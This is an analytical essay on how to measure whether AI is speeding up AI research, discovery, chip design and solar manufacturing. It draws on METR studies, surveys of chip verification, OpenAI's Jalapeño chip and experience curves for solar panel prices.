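The first two rows of the table come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which found that some innovations save far more compute in large models than in small ones. Developers of the largest models have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers have gained about as much from algorithms as from better hardware.

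A model's error falls roughly as a power of its size and of the amount of training data. If an innovation changes the exponent, its benefit grows as models get larger. Ho and colleagues tested for such changes and judged them negligible, which directly contradicts Gundlach and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues agree with Gundlach's team and consider the evidence conclusive that innovations help more at large scale.

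They illustrate the consequences with an extreme case, in which

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*,

where *T* is training compute. If *A* and *T* are both 100, capability is 10,000. Improving the algorithms tenfold changes nothing, because *T* is now the smaller number. If the company then also trains with ten times as much compute, capability jumps to 1,000,000. In a world like this, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making progress, however clever they were.

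A company that trains ever larger models can also appear to make faster algorithmic progress without discovering anything, because its existing methods yield larger gains as models grow. An apparent acceleration is therefore much more convincing if it also shows up in small models.

Gundlach and colleagues add that such innovations show only modest gains in small tests, so researchers may not recognise their value without a large and expensive run. Limits on compute could then slow the discovery of algorithms as well as their use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more optimistic explanation, that companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were planning to train large models. Automated researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have strong reason to look for algorithms that work well at small scale, as academics with little compute already do.

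### Testing whether compute limits research

AI researchers also need compute for experiments. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If every idea needs a large experiment, a thousand automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute. Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

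Whitfill and Cheryl Wu compared how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed, but their results were inconclusive. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham say that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and experimental compute to research teams and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of human labour could cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

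Comparing the three answers would indicate how well extra researchers can substitute for compute. Suppose managers say that doubling both researchers and compute would double their progress. If doubling researchers alone would give 1.46 times the progress and doubling compute alone 1.37 times (the figures that Greenblatt's formula for research implies), the two gains multiply to 2, and extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of compute. If each doubling alone gives only 1.1 times the progress, the product is 1.2, far below 2, and adding one input helps little without adding the other. The survey would have the usual weakness of self-reports, but it would cost almost nothing.

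Cunningham and other researchers at METR had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task and may not hold for newer models, but it shows that large early gains can be followed by little further progress.

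An acceleration can also stop because AI improves only part of the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve accounts for most of the cost.

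### Feedback through revenue, compute and data

So far the number of chips has been fixed. In practice, a better model can earn more money, which pays for more compute and data, which help make a still better model. When Cunningham and colleagues add these links, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration becomes

(software loop) + (loop through training compute and data) + (loop through compute for research) > 1.

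The middle term is the percentage by which revenue rises when capability rises by 1%, multiplied by the percentage by which capability rises when training compute and data both rise by 1%. If those numbers were 0.5 and 0.6, the term would be 0.3, and the other two terms would have to add up to only 0.7. A software loop too weak to sustain itself could then be enough to bring the total to 1. The middle term could even exceed 1 without any algorithmic progress.

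This route is slower, because companies have to build data centres and buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues need five more elasticities to estimate it, and nobody has measured most of them well. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. AI companies' revenue has nevertheless grown about threefold a year.

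But most of the companies' money still comes from investors, who pay for what they expect AI to do. A rise in research budgets after a new model comes out may show only that investors are enthusiastic. AI could also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the work customers pay for, and then this loop would stay weak.

### METR's search for faster discovery

If AI speeds up research, people should be making discoveries faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush (August 2026), collects public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms and looks for changes in slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

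Security flaws showed the sharpest change.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8× | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encrypts data) | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11× | 18, perhaps 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8× | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5× | 26 |

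At Firefox and Microsoft, the discoveries credited to AI explain only a small part of the increase. Many people may have used AI without saying so, or fear of AI-assisted attacks may have made everyone search harder. Funding also matters, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of access to Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws. The additional flaws may also be less serious. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, disclosed flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10%. That gap could close, since attacks often come months or years after disclosure.

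METR thought that mathematics had probably accelerated but had trouble measuring it. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but paper counts are poor evidence of acceleration. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers contained no more theorems, tables or figures than before, and that output per author had risen mostly because papers had more co-authors. METR therefore also checked five established lists of open problems and found that AI had helped solve three of the listed problems in 2026, which it called weak evidence.

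METR found no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress, the area that matters most for AI R&D. It tracked seven data series, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of a commercial optimisation program and the time needed to train two small AI models. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. In the NanoGPT competition, METR found five contributions credited to AI, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. An AI system also cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, but earlier improvements to the record were similar in size.

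METR found this puzzling, because in January researchers had used a simple AI method to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. One possible explanation is that AI companies have little reason to publish improvements to their own training. Another is that Anthropic limits how much its public Fable 5 model helps with developing frontier AI, so people who enter public competitions may have weaker tools than the company's own researchers. The flat series are therefore evidence against a broad acceleration in algorithms, but much weaker evidence against one inside AI companies.

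One of the seven has changed a lot since August. It tracks the exponent *ω*, where multiplying two very large *n* × *n* matrices takes roughly *n*^*ω* steps. Six human improvements after 2010 lowered the best proved value by 0.0024, to about 2.371. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that a model at OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October, a drop about 50 times as large. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a November paper that puts the exponent at exactly 2.25, which would mean it can't be lowered further.

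AI models spend most of their compute multiplying matrices, but thezvi notes that nobody has found a case where the new method for doing this is faster in practice. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI released in October, though he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas. A discovery can greatly change one of METR's series without making AI cheaper to train.

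### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

The evidence from mathematics became much stronger after METR's study. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any earlier year was four, so the recent yearly rate is 16 times the old record. No plausible change in funding or in the number of mathematicians could explain this increase.

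The count also answers some objections to earlier claims about AI and discovery. One is that a company can choose problems that suit its model, but djbinder's ranking depends on what mathematicians write about. Some critics also suspected that AI was mostly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, 78 of 372, for the problems on which OpenAI announced results in October.

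The implications for AI research are less clear. Asya Bergal suggested years earlier, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, that the time people take to solve mathematical problems could help predict progress on open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that the two are alike. But most AI research is not theoretical. Mathematicians don't need experiments, and a computer can check a formal proof with little compute. According to Leech and colleagues, each of OpenAI's October results took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the cost per result would be about 11 times higher if failed attempts used as much compute as successful ones. Even then, it would be tiny compared with the cost of testing a training method whose benefits appear only in very large models.

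Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, drew a stronger conclusion after Claude and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. As thezvi reports, Yudkowsky argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. The NanoGPT competition is a good test of this argument because it has a clear goal and entries are timed. AI had contributed little to it by August, but the models behind the autumn's proofs were not public. If a company let such a model compete, the result would be better evidence about AI R&D than many more theorems.

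A count of solved problems also can't rise for long. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), says people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". At the pace of the past six months, the remaining 68 problems in djbinder's top 100 would last about a year. A new model may solve every problem within its reach almost at once, in which case the count would jump and then fall even if AI kept improving steadily. The count therefore shows that AI has become much better at mathematics, but not whether the improvement is speeding up.

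To track the improvement itself, researchers would need to know how often each new model succeeds on problems of similar difficulty. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not released data on the problems its model failed to solve. Totals without this information can be badly misleading. In late November, a website where volunteers let their AI agents work on open problems listed 2,616 as solved. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that many came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and that some agents had correctly proved a wrongly stated version of the problem. Credit can also be hard to assign. Epoch AI's *open problems* page describes a solution whose human authors could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's.

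### Spending, compute and headcount inside AI companies

Discoveries are a late sign of automation, and companies can keep them secret. Observers can instead track what AI companies put into research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and rates three as relatively easy for companies to collect: capital's share of research spending, the division of compute between uses, and the number of researchers. Toner and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommend similar metrics. Outsiders can already roughly estimate headcount and compute use from public sources, but only the companies could provide the details.

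Capital's share should rise if companies replace researchers with AI, since they would pay for chips instead of salaries. But it also rises when a company buys more chips without replacing anyone. A company that spends $1 billion on research staff and $2 billion on compute has a capital share of 67%. If it doubles its compute budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 80%, though the same people are doing the same work. A shortage that raises chip prices would have a similar effect.

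Data on how compute is divided are more informative if they separate the compute used to run AI systems that do research from the compute used for experiments and training. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth doesn't show how large the share is, since a rise from 0.01% to 1% would be 100-fold, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of research spending goes to running AI. The share could also rise without AI doing more useful research, because a new model takes more compute to run or because staff leave agents working on things nobody needs.

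Their model gives an idea of how large the share would have to be. They assume that a company spends its money efficiently, so an input's share of spending reflects its importance for research. The gain in research effort per index point is then

*γ* × (share of research spending that goes to running AI),

where *γ* describes how much a better model is worth compared with running more copies of the old one. Older studies imply a *γ* between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI at the higher value, and all of it at the lower one. If returns to research are 2.1 instead of 1, between a quarter and a half would be enough. The value of *γ* is uncertain because it combines two studies of different tasks and older models, but a company that spends only a few per cent of its research budget this way would be far below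 the threshold on any of these assumptions.

Toner and colleagues suggest also separating experiments that people designed from those that AI designed. This would show how far managers trust AI's judgement about what to investigate, which coding statistics don't measure. But managers could give AI the unimportant experiments that use little compute, so the counts would be more informative if weighted by compute.

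Headcount is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and such growth can speed up progress without any automation. The totals also include salespeople and lawyers. If a company stops hiring junior engineers but keeps hiring senior scientists, it may expect AI to take over the junior work, or it may be short of money. Toner and colleagues warn that changes in hiring could be a late signal, because AI may take over employees' work well before companies change whom they employ.

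Headcount is a more useful indicator when combined with compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose staff and experimental compute each account for half of a company's research spending, and staff, compute and efficiency all triple every year. If the company then stops hiring while compute keeps tripling, research effort without AI would grow only 1.7-fold a year. With returns of 1, efficiency growth should gradually slow to the same rate. If efficiency still triples every year for several years, AI is probably supplying the missing effort. One year of tripling would not be enough evidence, since a new training method, like the one behind reasoning models in 2024, could produce the same result.

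## Time and labour needed to design a chip

AI companies get more compute partly because engineers keep designing better chips. Engineers now use AI for some of that work, which is the beginning of what Forethought calls the chip technology loop. Chip design is a good place to look for early effects of AI because almost all the work before manufacturing is done on computers.

| Step | What engineers do | Does it wait on a physical chip? |
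| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Decide what the chip must do, and its speed, power and size | No |
| Logic | Describe the circuits in a kind of code | No |
| Verification | Check in simulation that the circuits behave as specified | Mostly no; some teams also run the design on a reprogrammable chip |
| Physical layout | Turn the code into gates, place and wire them, and fix signals that arrive too late | No |
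| Release to the factory, or "tape-out" | Send off the finished layout | No |
| Testing and repair | Test the first chips, correct faults and send a new version, or "respin" | Yes |
| Qualification | Check that the chip is reliable enough for mass production | Yes |

The steps overlap, since a signal that is too slow in the layout can force engineers to rewrite the logic and verify it again. Verification is usually the largest job. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and checking a billion pairs a second would take more than 500 years, so engineers have to choose a tiny sample that is likely to expose mistakes. They can't correct a finished chip with a software update. The masks that carry a 2-nanometre design onto wafers cost more than $30 million a set, according to *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026).

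The most direct measure of progress is the number of months from specification to release. Engineer-years per design matter too, because a team of 200 that takes two years uses 400 engineer-years, and AI could halve that without bringing the release any closer. Both figures also fall when a company designs a simpler chip or reuses old circuits, so they need to be reported with the share of designs that work on first manufacture. The chip's power, speed and area are informative only when comparing chips on the same process node, because a newer node improves all three even if the design work is no better.

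Companies rarely publish how many engineer-years a chip takes to design, and the usual figures for time are rough. In *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), the start-up Verkor, which builds AI agents for chip design, says that designing a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months, hundreds of engineers and well over $400 million. Verkor cites no source for these figures and has an interest in making conventional design look slow.

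### Fewer chips work the first time

The best public baseline is a survey of chip engineers that Wilson Research Group runs every two years for Siemens, which sells verification software. The engineers report whether their latest design worked the first time it was manufactured and whether the project was on schedule.

| Survey | Designs that worked on first manufacture | Projects behind schedule |
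| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | "most" |

Siemens reported with its 2022 results that the success rate had been about 30% for the previous 20 years. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), also from Siemens, gives the latest figure.

Part of the decline may come from a change in who answers the survey. It recruited people from industry lists until 2022 and through a commercial sample provider from 2024, according to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. This makes the drop from 24% to 14% hard to interpret. However, success also fell between 2020 and 2022 and between 2024 and 2026, when the method stayed the same. The 2026 survey had 320 participants who worked on custom chips rather than reprogrammable ones, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification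 Study* (2026), so 5% is about 16 people. Even with so few people, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the fall from 14% to 5% in a sample of this size.

AI was already common in these projects. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants report using AI or machine learning beyond pilot projects. Yet success became rarer, and verification still took about half of project time. A large AI speed-up in verification should have improved at least one of these results, but this is not strong evidence for the slow forecast.

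Only 9.0% of participants had AI broadly integrated into their verification work, and the survey's definition of AI includes older optimisation software.

Chips have also become harder to verify. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that success rates stayed level for most of 20 years while designs grew, so tools and methods must have been improving. AI could now be helping in the same way, with its effect hidden by even faster growth in complexity. Harry Foster, who leads the study, warns against blaming any single cause.

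Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that some large chipmakers budget for as many as four respins, so a failed first attempt does not always mean the plan has failed. In the same article, Matt Graham of the design-software company Cadence describes companies that went from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match. If this is common, engineer-years per chip were already falling before AI agents could do much design, and this may have contributed to the increase in respins.

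Comparing heavy users of AI with everyone else would be more informative than the overall trend, but the survey is too small to compare their success rates. If 9% of the 320 custom-chip participants have AI broadly integrated, that is about 29 people, and at a 5% success rate only one or two of them would report success. Late projects are common enough to compare between the two groups, provided their chips are similarly complex.

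### Google's layouts and a disputed comparison

Google was early to use AI in designing its own AI chips, called TPUs. Its AlphaChip system learns by trial and error to place blocks of circuitry on a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes that AlphaChip doesn't invent the architecture. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it had used the system for three generations of TPU.

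In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers reported that their method, AlphaChip, took less than six hours to produce chip layouts as good as or better than those of human designers. The comparison used confidential TPU blocks, so outsiders couldn't repeat it. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and tested it on public designs in 2023. Commercial software usually did better, and so did simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s. Google replied that the group had not first trained AlphaChip on other chips and had used far less compute than the original study.

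Google's objections are reasonable, but they don't establish that AlphaChip beats the best existing software given the same time and compute. Google has used AlphaChip for several TPUs, which shows that its engineers find it useful. But this is only weak evidence of how many months it saves, because layout is one of several design steps and designers already had software for it.

AlphaEvolve's contribution was smaller. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that it had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, and that the chip's designers had confirmed the change was correct. Google said that software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving, so AlphaEvolve's change probably did not improve the finished chip.

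### Processors designed by agents

The agents of 2026 do much more of the design work. Verkor gave its agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word description of a simple processor, and the agent produced a complete layout in 12 hours. It wrote the logic, compared the logic's behaviour with that of a standard simulator instruction by instruction, and traced each mismatch to its cause. The resulting processor, VerCore, would run at 1.48 GHz (the target was 1.6) and perform about as well as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011.

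Sceptics suggested that the underlying models had been trained on public designs of similar processors. That is harder to argue for Verkor's next project, VerTQ, a circuit that version 2.0 built in spring 2026. VerTQ implements a memory-saving method that Google had announced only weeks before, and Verkor knew of no existing hardware for it.

| Design | What people supplied | Complexity | Time | Manufactured? |
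| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerCore | 219-word description | Simple processor | 12 hours | No, simulated only |
| VerTQ | Short request and a published algorithm | Part of an AI chip, with 5,129 arithmetic units | 80 hours | No, laid out for a reprogrammable chip |
| Redwood, by Architect Labs | Specification by two architects | Chip that runs models with over a billion parameters | Under two weeks | No, runs on a reprogrammable chip |
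| Jalapeño, by OpenAI and Broadcom | Architecture and most decisions | Very large AI chip | Nine months | Yes |

Factories have made AI-designed chips before, but those chips were simple. Halfacree's *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design* describes a Chinese processor that AI designed in five hours. The processor is comparable to Intel's i486, a chip from 1989.

The gap between hours and months in the table exaggerates the speed-up. In its request for VerTQ, Verkor told the agent not to handle error conditions, which a commercial chip must handle. A shortage of simulation servers also limited the test of a full language model to 64 tokens, whereas real conversations run to thousands. Verification and timing used most of the agent's budget, as they do for human teams, and Krishna and colleagues found that human review was the main bottleneck.

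Manufacturing would test claims that simulation can't. The clock speed of Architect Labs' second design, a processor called Frostbite, fell from 800 MHz in early estimates to 500 MHz in the final layout. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional core, or 3.83 times on programs the agents had not used for tuning. Those figures come from simulation, and the company can't name the core it used for comparison. In June, Architect Labs expected AI-generated designs to reach tape-out on leading-edge nodes within the year, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*. Neither of its two published designs had reached tape-out when the company announced them.

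### OpenAI's nine-month chip

The best evidence from a real chip is Jalapeño, which runs trained models but does not train them. OpenAI (2026) says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which the company believes is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. A custom chip typically takes 18 to 24 months.

The design time depends on when counting starts. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) counts the nine months from the first logic code, when the team already had an architecture. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025. Sixteen months is still fast for a new team, but not much below the usual range.

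The speed also came from OpenAI's heavy spending, its experienced hires, and Broadcom's reuse of large amounts of its own circuitry from one customer's chip to the next. OpenAI says its models sped up "parts of" the design and optimisation, but it has not published an estimate of how long the work would have taken without them.

The evidence that AI improved individual circuits is better. OpenAI reports that AI-assisted changes made the matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic, 10% smaller. If that unit filled a third of the chip, the whole chip would shrink by about 3%. OpenAI's headline result, 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems, comes mostly from other changes, including newer memory and an architecture that moves data less.

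Nvidia's newer Rubin chip is a fairer comparison because it uses the same process node as Jalapeño. By Shan and colleagues' figures, Jalapeño's peak is about 19 quadrillion operations a second per kilowatt, and Rubin's is between 15 and 19, depending on its power setting. The comparison is rough because the two chips use slightly different number formats, but it provides no evidence that AI-assisted circuits are far ahead of those designed by Nvidia's engineers.

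OpenAI has since applied its models to other companies' chips. In November 2026, it reported improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area on circuits in AMD's flagship graphics chip, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. OpenAI described this as roughly a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture. This result is probably the strongest sign so far that AI improves circuits faster than experts do alone, although 14% is the best case, and a first pass over old code may find savings that a second pass won't.

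OpenAI also had successive models redesign two small open-source processors for higher speed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed best and cost the least. The test gives a score of zero to any design that doesn't work, and anyone could repeat it cheaply with each new model. But because both processors are tiny, it leaves out the coordination and verification that take most of the time on a large chip.

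### From a finished design to more compute

Jalapeño shows how long it takes to deploy a chip at scale after its design is finished. The first chips reached the laboratory in the first half of 2026, and a revised version with about 25% better performance per watt was in the factory by August. OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most production in late 2027.

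The project took about 40 months from the first hiring to that point, and the well-known nine months were less than a quarter of that time. If AI had done the work of those nine months instantly, the whole project would have taken 31 months, a speed-up of 1.3 times. Even the first deployment would have come only 1.45 times as fast.

Slower projects have more to gain. Krishna and colleagues predict that teams with AI agents will finish the most complex designs in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. With Jalapeño's two years from tape-out to volume production added, the whole project would take 27 to 30 months instead of 42 to 60, or roughly half to two thirds as long. Respins could reduce the saving, since each one sends the chip back through the factory.

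Finishing each chip sooner would not necessarily make chips improve faster. Companies work on several generations at once, and OpenAI was deep into developing its second chip before it deployed the first. Suppose a company releases a chip every year, each 1.5 times as good as the last, and AI cuts a year from every design. The chip planned for 2030 arrives in 2029, but the next one still follows a year later, so the company gains a year once and then improves at the old pace. To accelerate, it would have to release new generations more often or improve each one more, and both depend partly on new process nodes and factory capacity. In *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, Peddie already sees hardware supply and data centre operations, rather than design, as the constraints on OpenAI's chip.

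AI can make chips more productive much sooner by improving the software that runs on them than by designing new ones. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written code ran selected parts of one model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. If those parts took half the running time, the whole model would run 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, without waiting for a factory to make a new chip. If an AI company gets more from its compute in 2027, AI-written software could easily account for more of the gain than AI-designed circuits.

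The second generation of Jalapeño should be a better test of faster design than the first, because OpenAI will have experience and much stronger models. OpenAI could report the months from first logic code to tape-out, the engineer-years, the number of respins and the share of circuitry carried over from the first generation. A fall from nine months to six would be weak evidence that AI helped, since second versions usually reuse a lot of the first. It would be hard to explain without AI how a smaller team finished a largely new design in three months with no extra respins.

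## Solar panel factories as an easier test

Chipmakers publish very little about how well their factories perform. Like chips, solar panels start as silicon wafers, but they are much simpler to make and their prices and output are public, so they might show an effect of AI earlier, as Wiblin noted in the 80,000 Hours interview.

Solar panel factories can serve as an early test for chip factories only if AI helps with simple production before it helps with difficult production. Solar factories also have to adopt AI at least as early as chip factories do, and outsiders have to be able to see the improvement and tell what caused it.

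The first assumption is plausible. A short process has fewer steps that can delay the rest, and engineers who change a machine's settings soon learn whether the change worked. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi says in *Smart Manufacturing and Digitalization* that its plant in Jiaxing makes a panel every 16 seconds. If that is the rate of a single production line, the line makes 5,400 panels a day, and even a small change in the share of faulty panels would be visible within days.

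The second assumption is doubtful. The industry's yearly technology roadmap, ITRPV (2026), sorts solar cell factories into four levels. At level 1, machines send data to a central server. At level 2, staff can see useful data in real time. At level 3, software suggests improvements, and at level 4 it adjusts the machines by itself. Only about 19% of factories have reached level 2 or higher, and a quarter cannot trace a wafer's path through the factory. AI will struggle to find the cause of a fault if nobody recorded which machines handled the faulty cell.

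Even a large success in solar might not carry over to chips. The silver lines on a solar cell are about 20 micrometres wide, roughly a thousand times wider than the finest features of an advanced chip. A solar cell with a small flaw usually still works but produces less power, while one tiny defect can ruin a chip. AI could also raise chip yields without any gain appearing in solar factories, because chipmakers keep far better records and can gain much more from each wafer they save.

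### What solar manufacturers make public

Manufacturers melt purified silicon, pull it into a large crystal and saw the crystal into wafers with diamond-coated wire. To turn a wafer into a cell, they add boron to create the electrical junction, coat the surfaces to reduce losses, and print the silver lines that carry the current. They then connect the cells, seal them behind glass and measure each panel's power.

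The table lists the main quantities that outsiders can follow. The figures come from ITRPV and, for silver, from PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026).

| Quantity | Recent figure | What can change it besides AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panel price | 9 cents per watt at the end of 2025 | Overcapacity, material prices, taxes |
| Panel efficiency (share of sunlight converted to electricity) | 23.5% for the leading design, called TOPCon | New cell designs |
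| Shipments | 706 gigawatts (GW) in 2025 | Demand for panels |
| Factory capacity | 1,460 GW a year | Subsidies |
| Silver in the cells | About 10 milligrams per watt | The price of silver |
| Yield (share of cells or panels without serious faults) | Rarely public | Age of the machines, experience of the staff |

*中国光伏产业发展路线图（2024-2025 年）*, the roadmap from China's solar industry association (CPIA), is more detailed, with 76 indicators. But even simple totals are uncertain. ITRPV reports that shipments rose slightly in 2025, from 703 to 706 GW, while Enerdata's *The new Global Reality for PV Module Manufacturers* (2026) reports that they fell by 6% to 643 GW.

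According to both sources, the world's panel factories ran at about half their capacity. A factory with idle machines makes as many panels as it can sell, so if AI made its lines 20% faster, the factory would probably run them for fewer hours. Total output is therefore a poor indicator of whether AI has sped up production.

### How far prices would have to fall

Price has the longest record. In many industries, cost falls by a roughly fixed share each time cumulative output doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. The fixed share is the learning rate, and

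new price = old price × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings).

ITRPV estimates that solar panels had a learning rate of 26% from 1976 to 2025, meaning that the price fell by 26% each time total shipments doubled. Manufacturers had shipped 3,178 GW by the end of 2025. If they keep shipping 706 GW a year, the next doubling will take four and a half years and, at the same learning rate, lower the price from 9 cents per watt to 6.7.

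To suggest a new cause, prices would have to fall further below the curve than they normally stray. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) tested such curves on about 50 technologies, from beer to transistors, and measured how large the forecast errors usually are. For a price *τ* years ahead, based on *T* years of data, the variance of the error in the logarithm of the price is approximately

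*σ*² × (1 + *ρ*)² / (1 + *ρ*²) × (*τ* + *τ*² / (*T* − 1)).

Here *σ* is the size of the yearly noise, 0.145 for solar panels, and *ρ* describes how far one year's noise carries over into the next, 0.19 on average. The solar data covered 41 years. For a forecast one year ahead, the formula gives a variance of 0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.17. The lower end of the 95% range is 1.96 standard deviations below the curve, or about 29% lower.

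| Years after 2025 | Price on the curve | Fall below the curve needed to leave the 95% range | Price at that point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.2 cents per watt | 29% | 5.9 cents |
| 3 | 7.2 cents | 45% | 4.0 cents |
| 5 | 6.5 cents | 55% | 3.0 cents |

These are enormous price falls. According to PV Tech, the silver in a cell alone cost about 2.5 cents per watt in June 2026, so a panel price of 3 cents in 2030 would be nearly impossible unless manufacturers used much less silver or silver became cheaper. AI could therefore make solar factories considerably more productive without lowering prices enough for this test to detect.

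The curve itself is also uncertain. If ITRPV uses only the data since 2006, when mass production began in China, the learning rate is 40.8% and the expected price in 2030 is 5.1 cents instead of 6.5. A plain time trend, which predicted prices almost as well as the learning curve in the 2017 study, gives 4.9 cents. That study also stresses that although costs and cumulative output are clearly correlated, nobody has established that one causes the other.

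### The price war

The test already gave a false alarm in 2023. Manufacturers shipped 502 GW that year, and panel prices fell by 50% (pv magazine, 2024). Those shipments raised the cumulative total from about 1,270 to 1,770 GW, which should have lowered prices by about 13%. Prices ended the year roughly 43% below the curve, far outside the normal range.

The main cause was overcapacity. After China announced its climate targets in 2020, local governments offered solar companies land, tax breaks and cheap finance, according to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*. By 2024, the world's factories could make more than twice as many panels as people installed, and companies cut prices to keep their customers. The price of purified silicon fell by more than 70% in 2023, which made panels cheaper to produce whether or not their manufacturers used AI.

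Since then, AI has improved a lot and panels have become more expensive. The benchmark export price for Chinese panels was 10.6 cents per watt on November 17, 2026, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). TaiyangNews' *PV Market Faces Lower Demand And Persistent Overcapacity* attributes higher manufacturing costs in early 2026 to silver, aluminium, the plastic that seals the cells, and a change in China's export tax rebate. These causes are unrelated to how well the factories run.

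Prices also differ from costs. More than 90% of China's major solar manufacturers are losing money, and the big manufacturers and silicon producers together lost almost $5.5 billion in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026). Spread over the 706 GW shipped that year, the losses come to about 0.8 cents per watt. This figure is rough, since some of these companies also sell other things, but it is about as large as the fall the curve predicts for a whole year. Anyone who uses prices to look for an effect of AI should at least correct them for losses and the cost of materials.

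Efficiency is a cleaner measure than price because selling panels at a loss doesn't make them convert more sunlight. ITRPV's contributors expect ordinary silicon panels to reach 26.3% efficiency in about ten years. If mass-produced panels reached that level in five, efficiency would be rising about twice as fast as expected.

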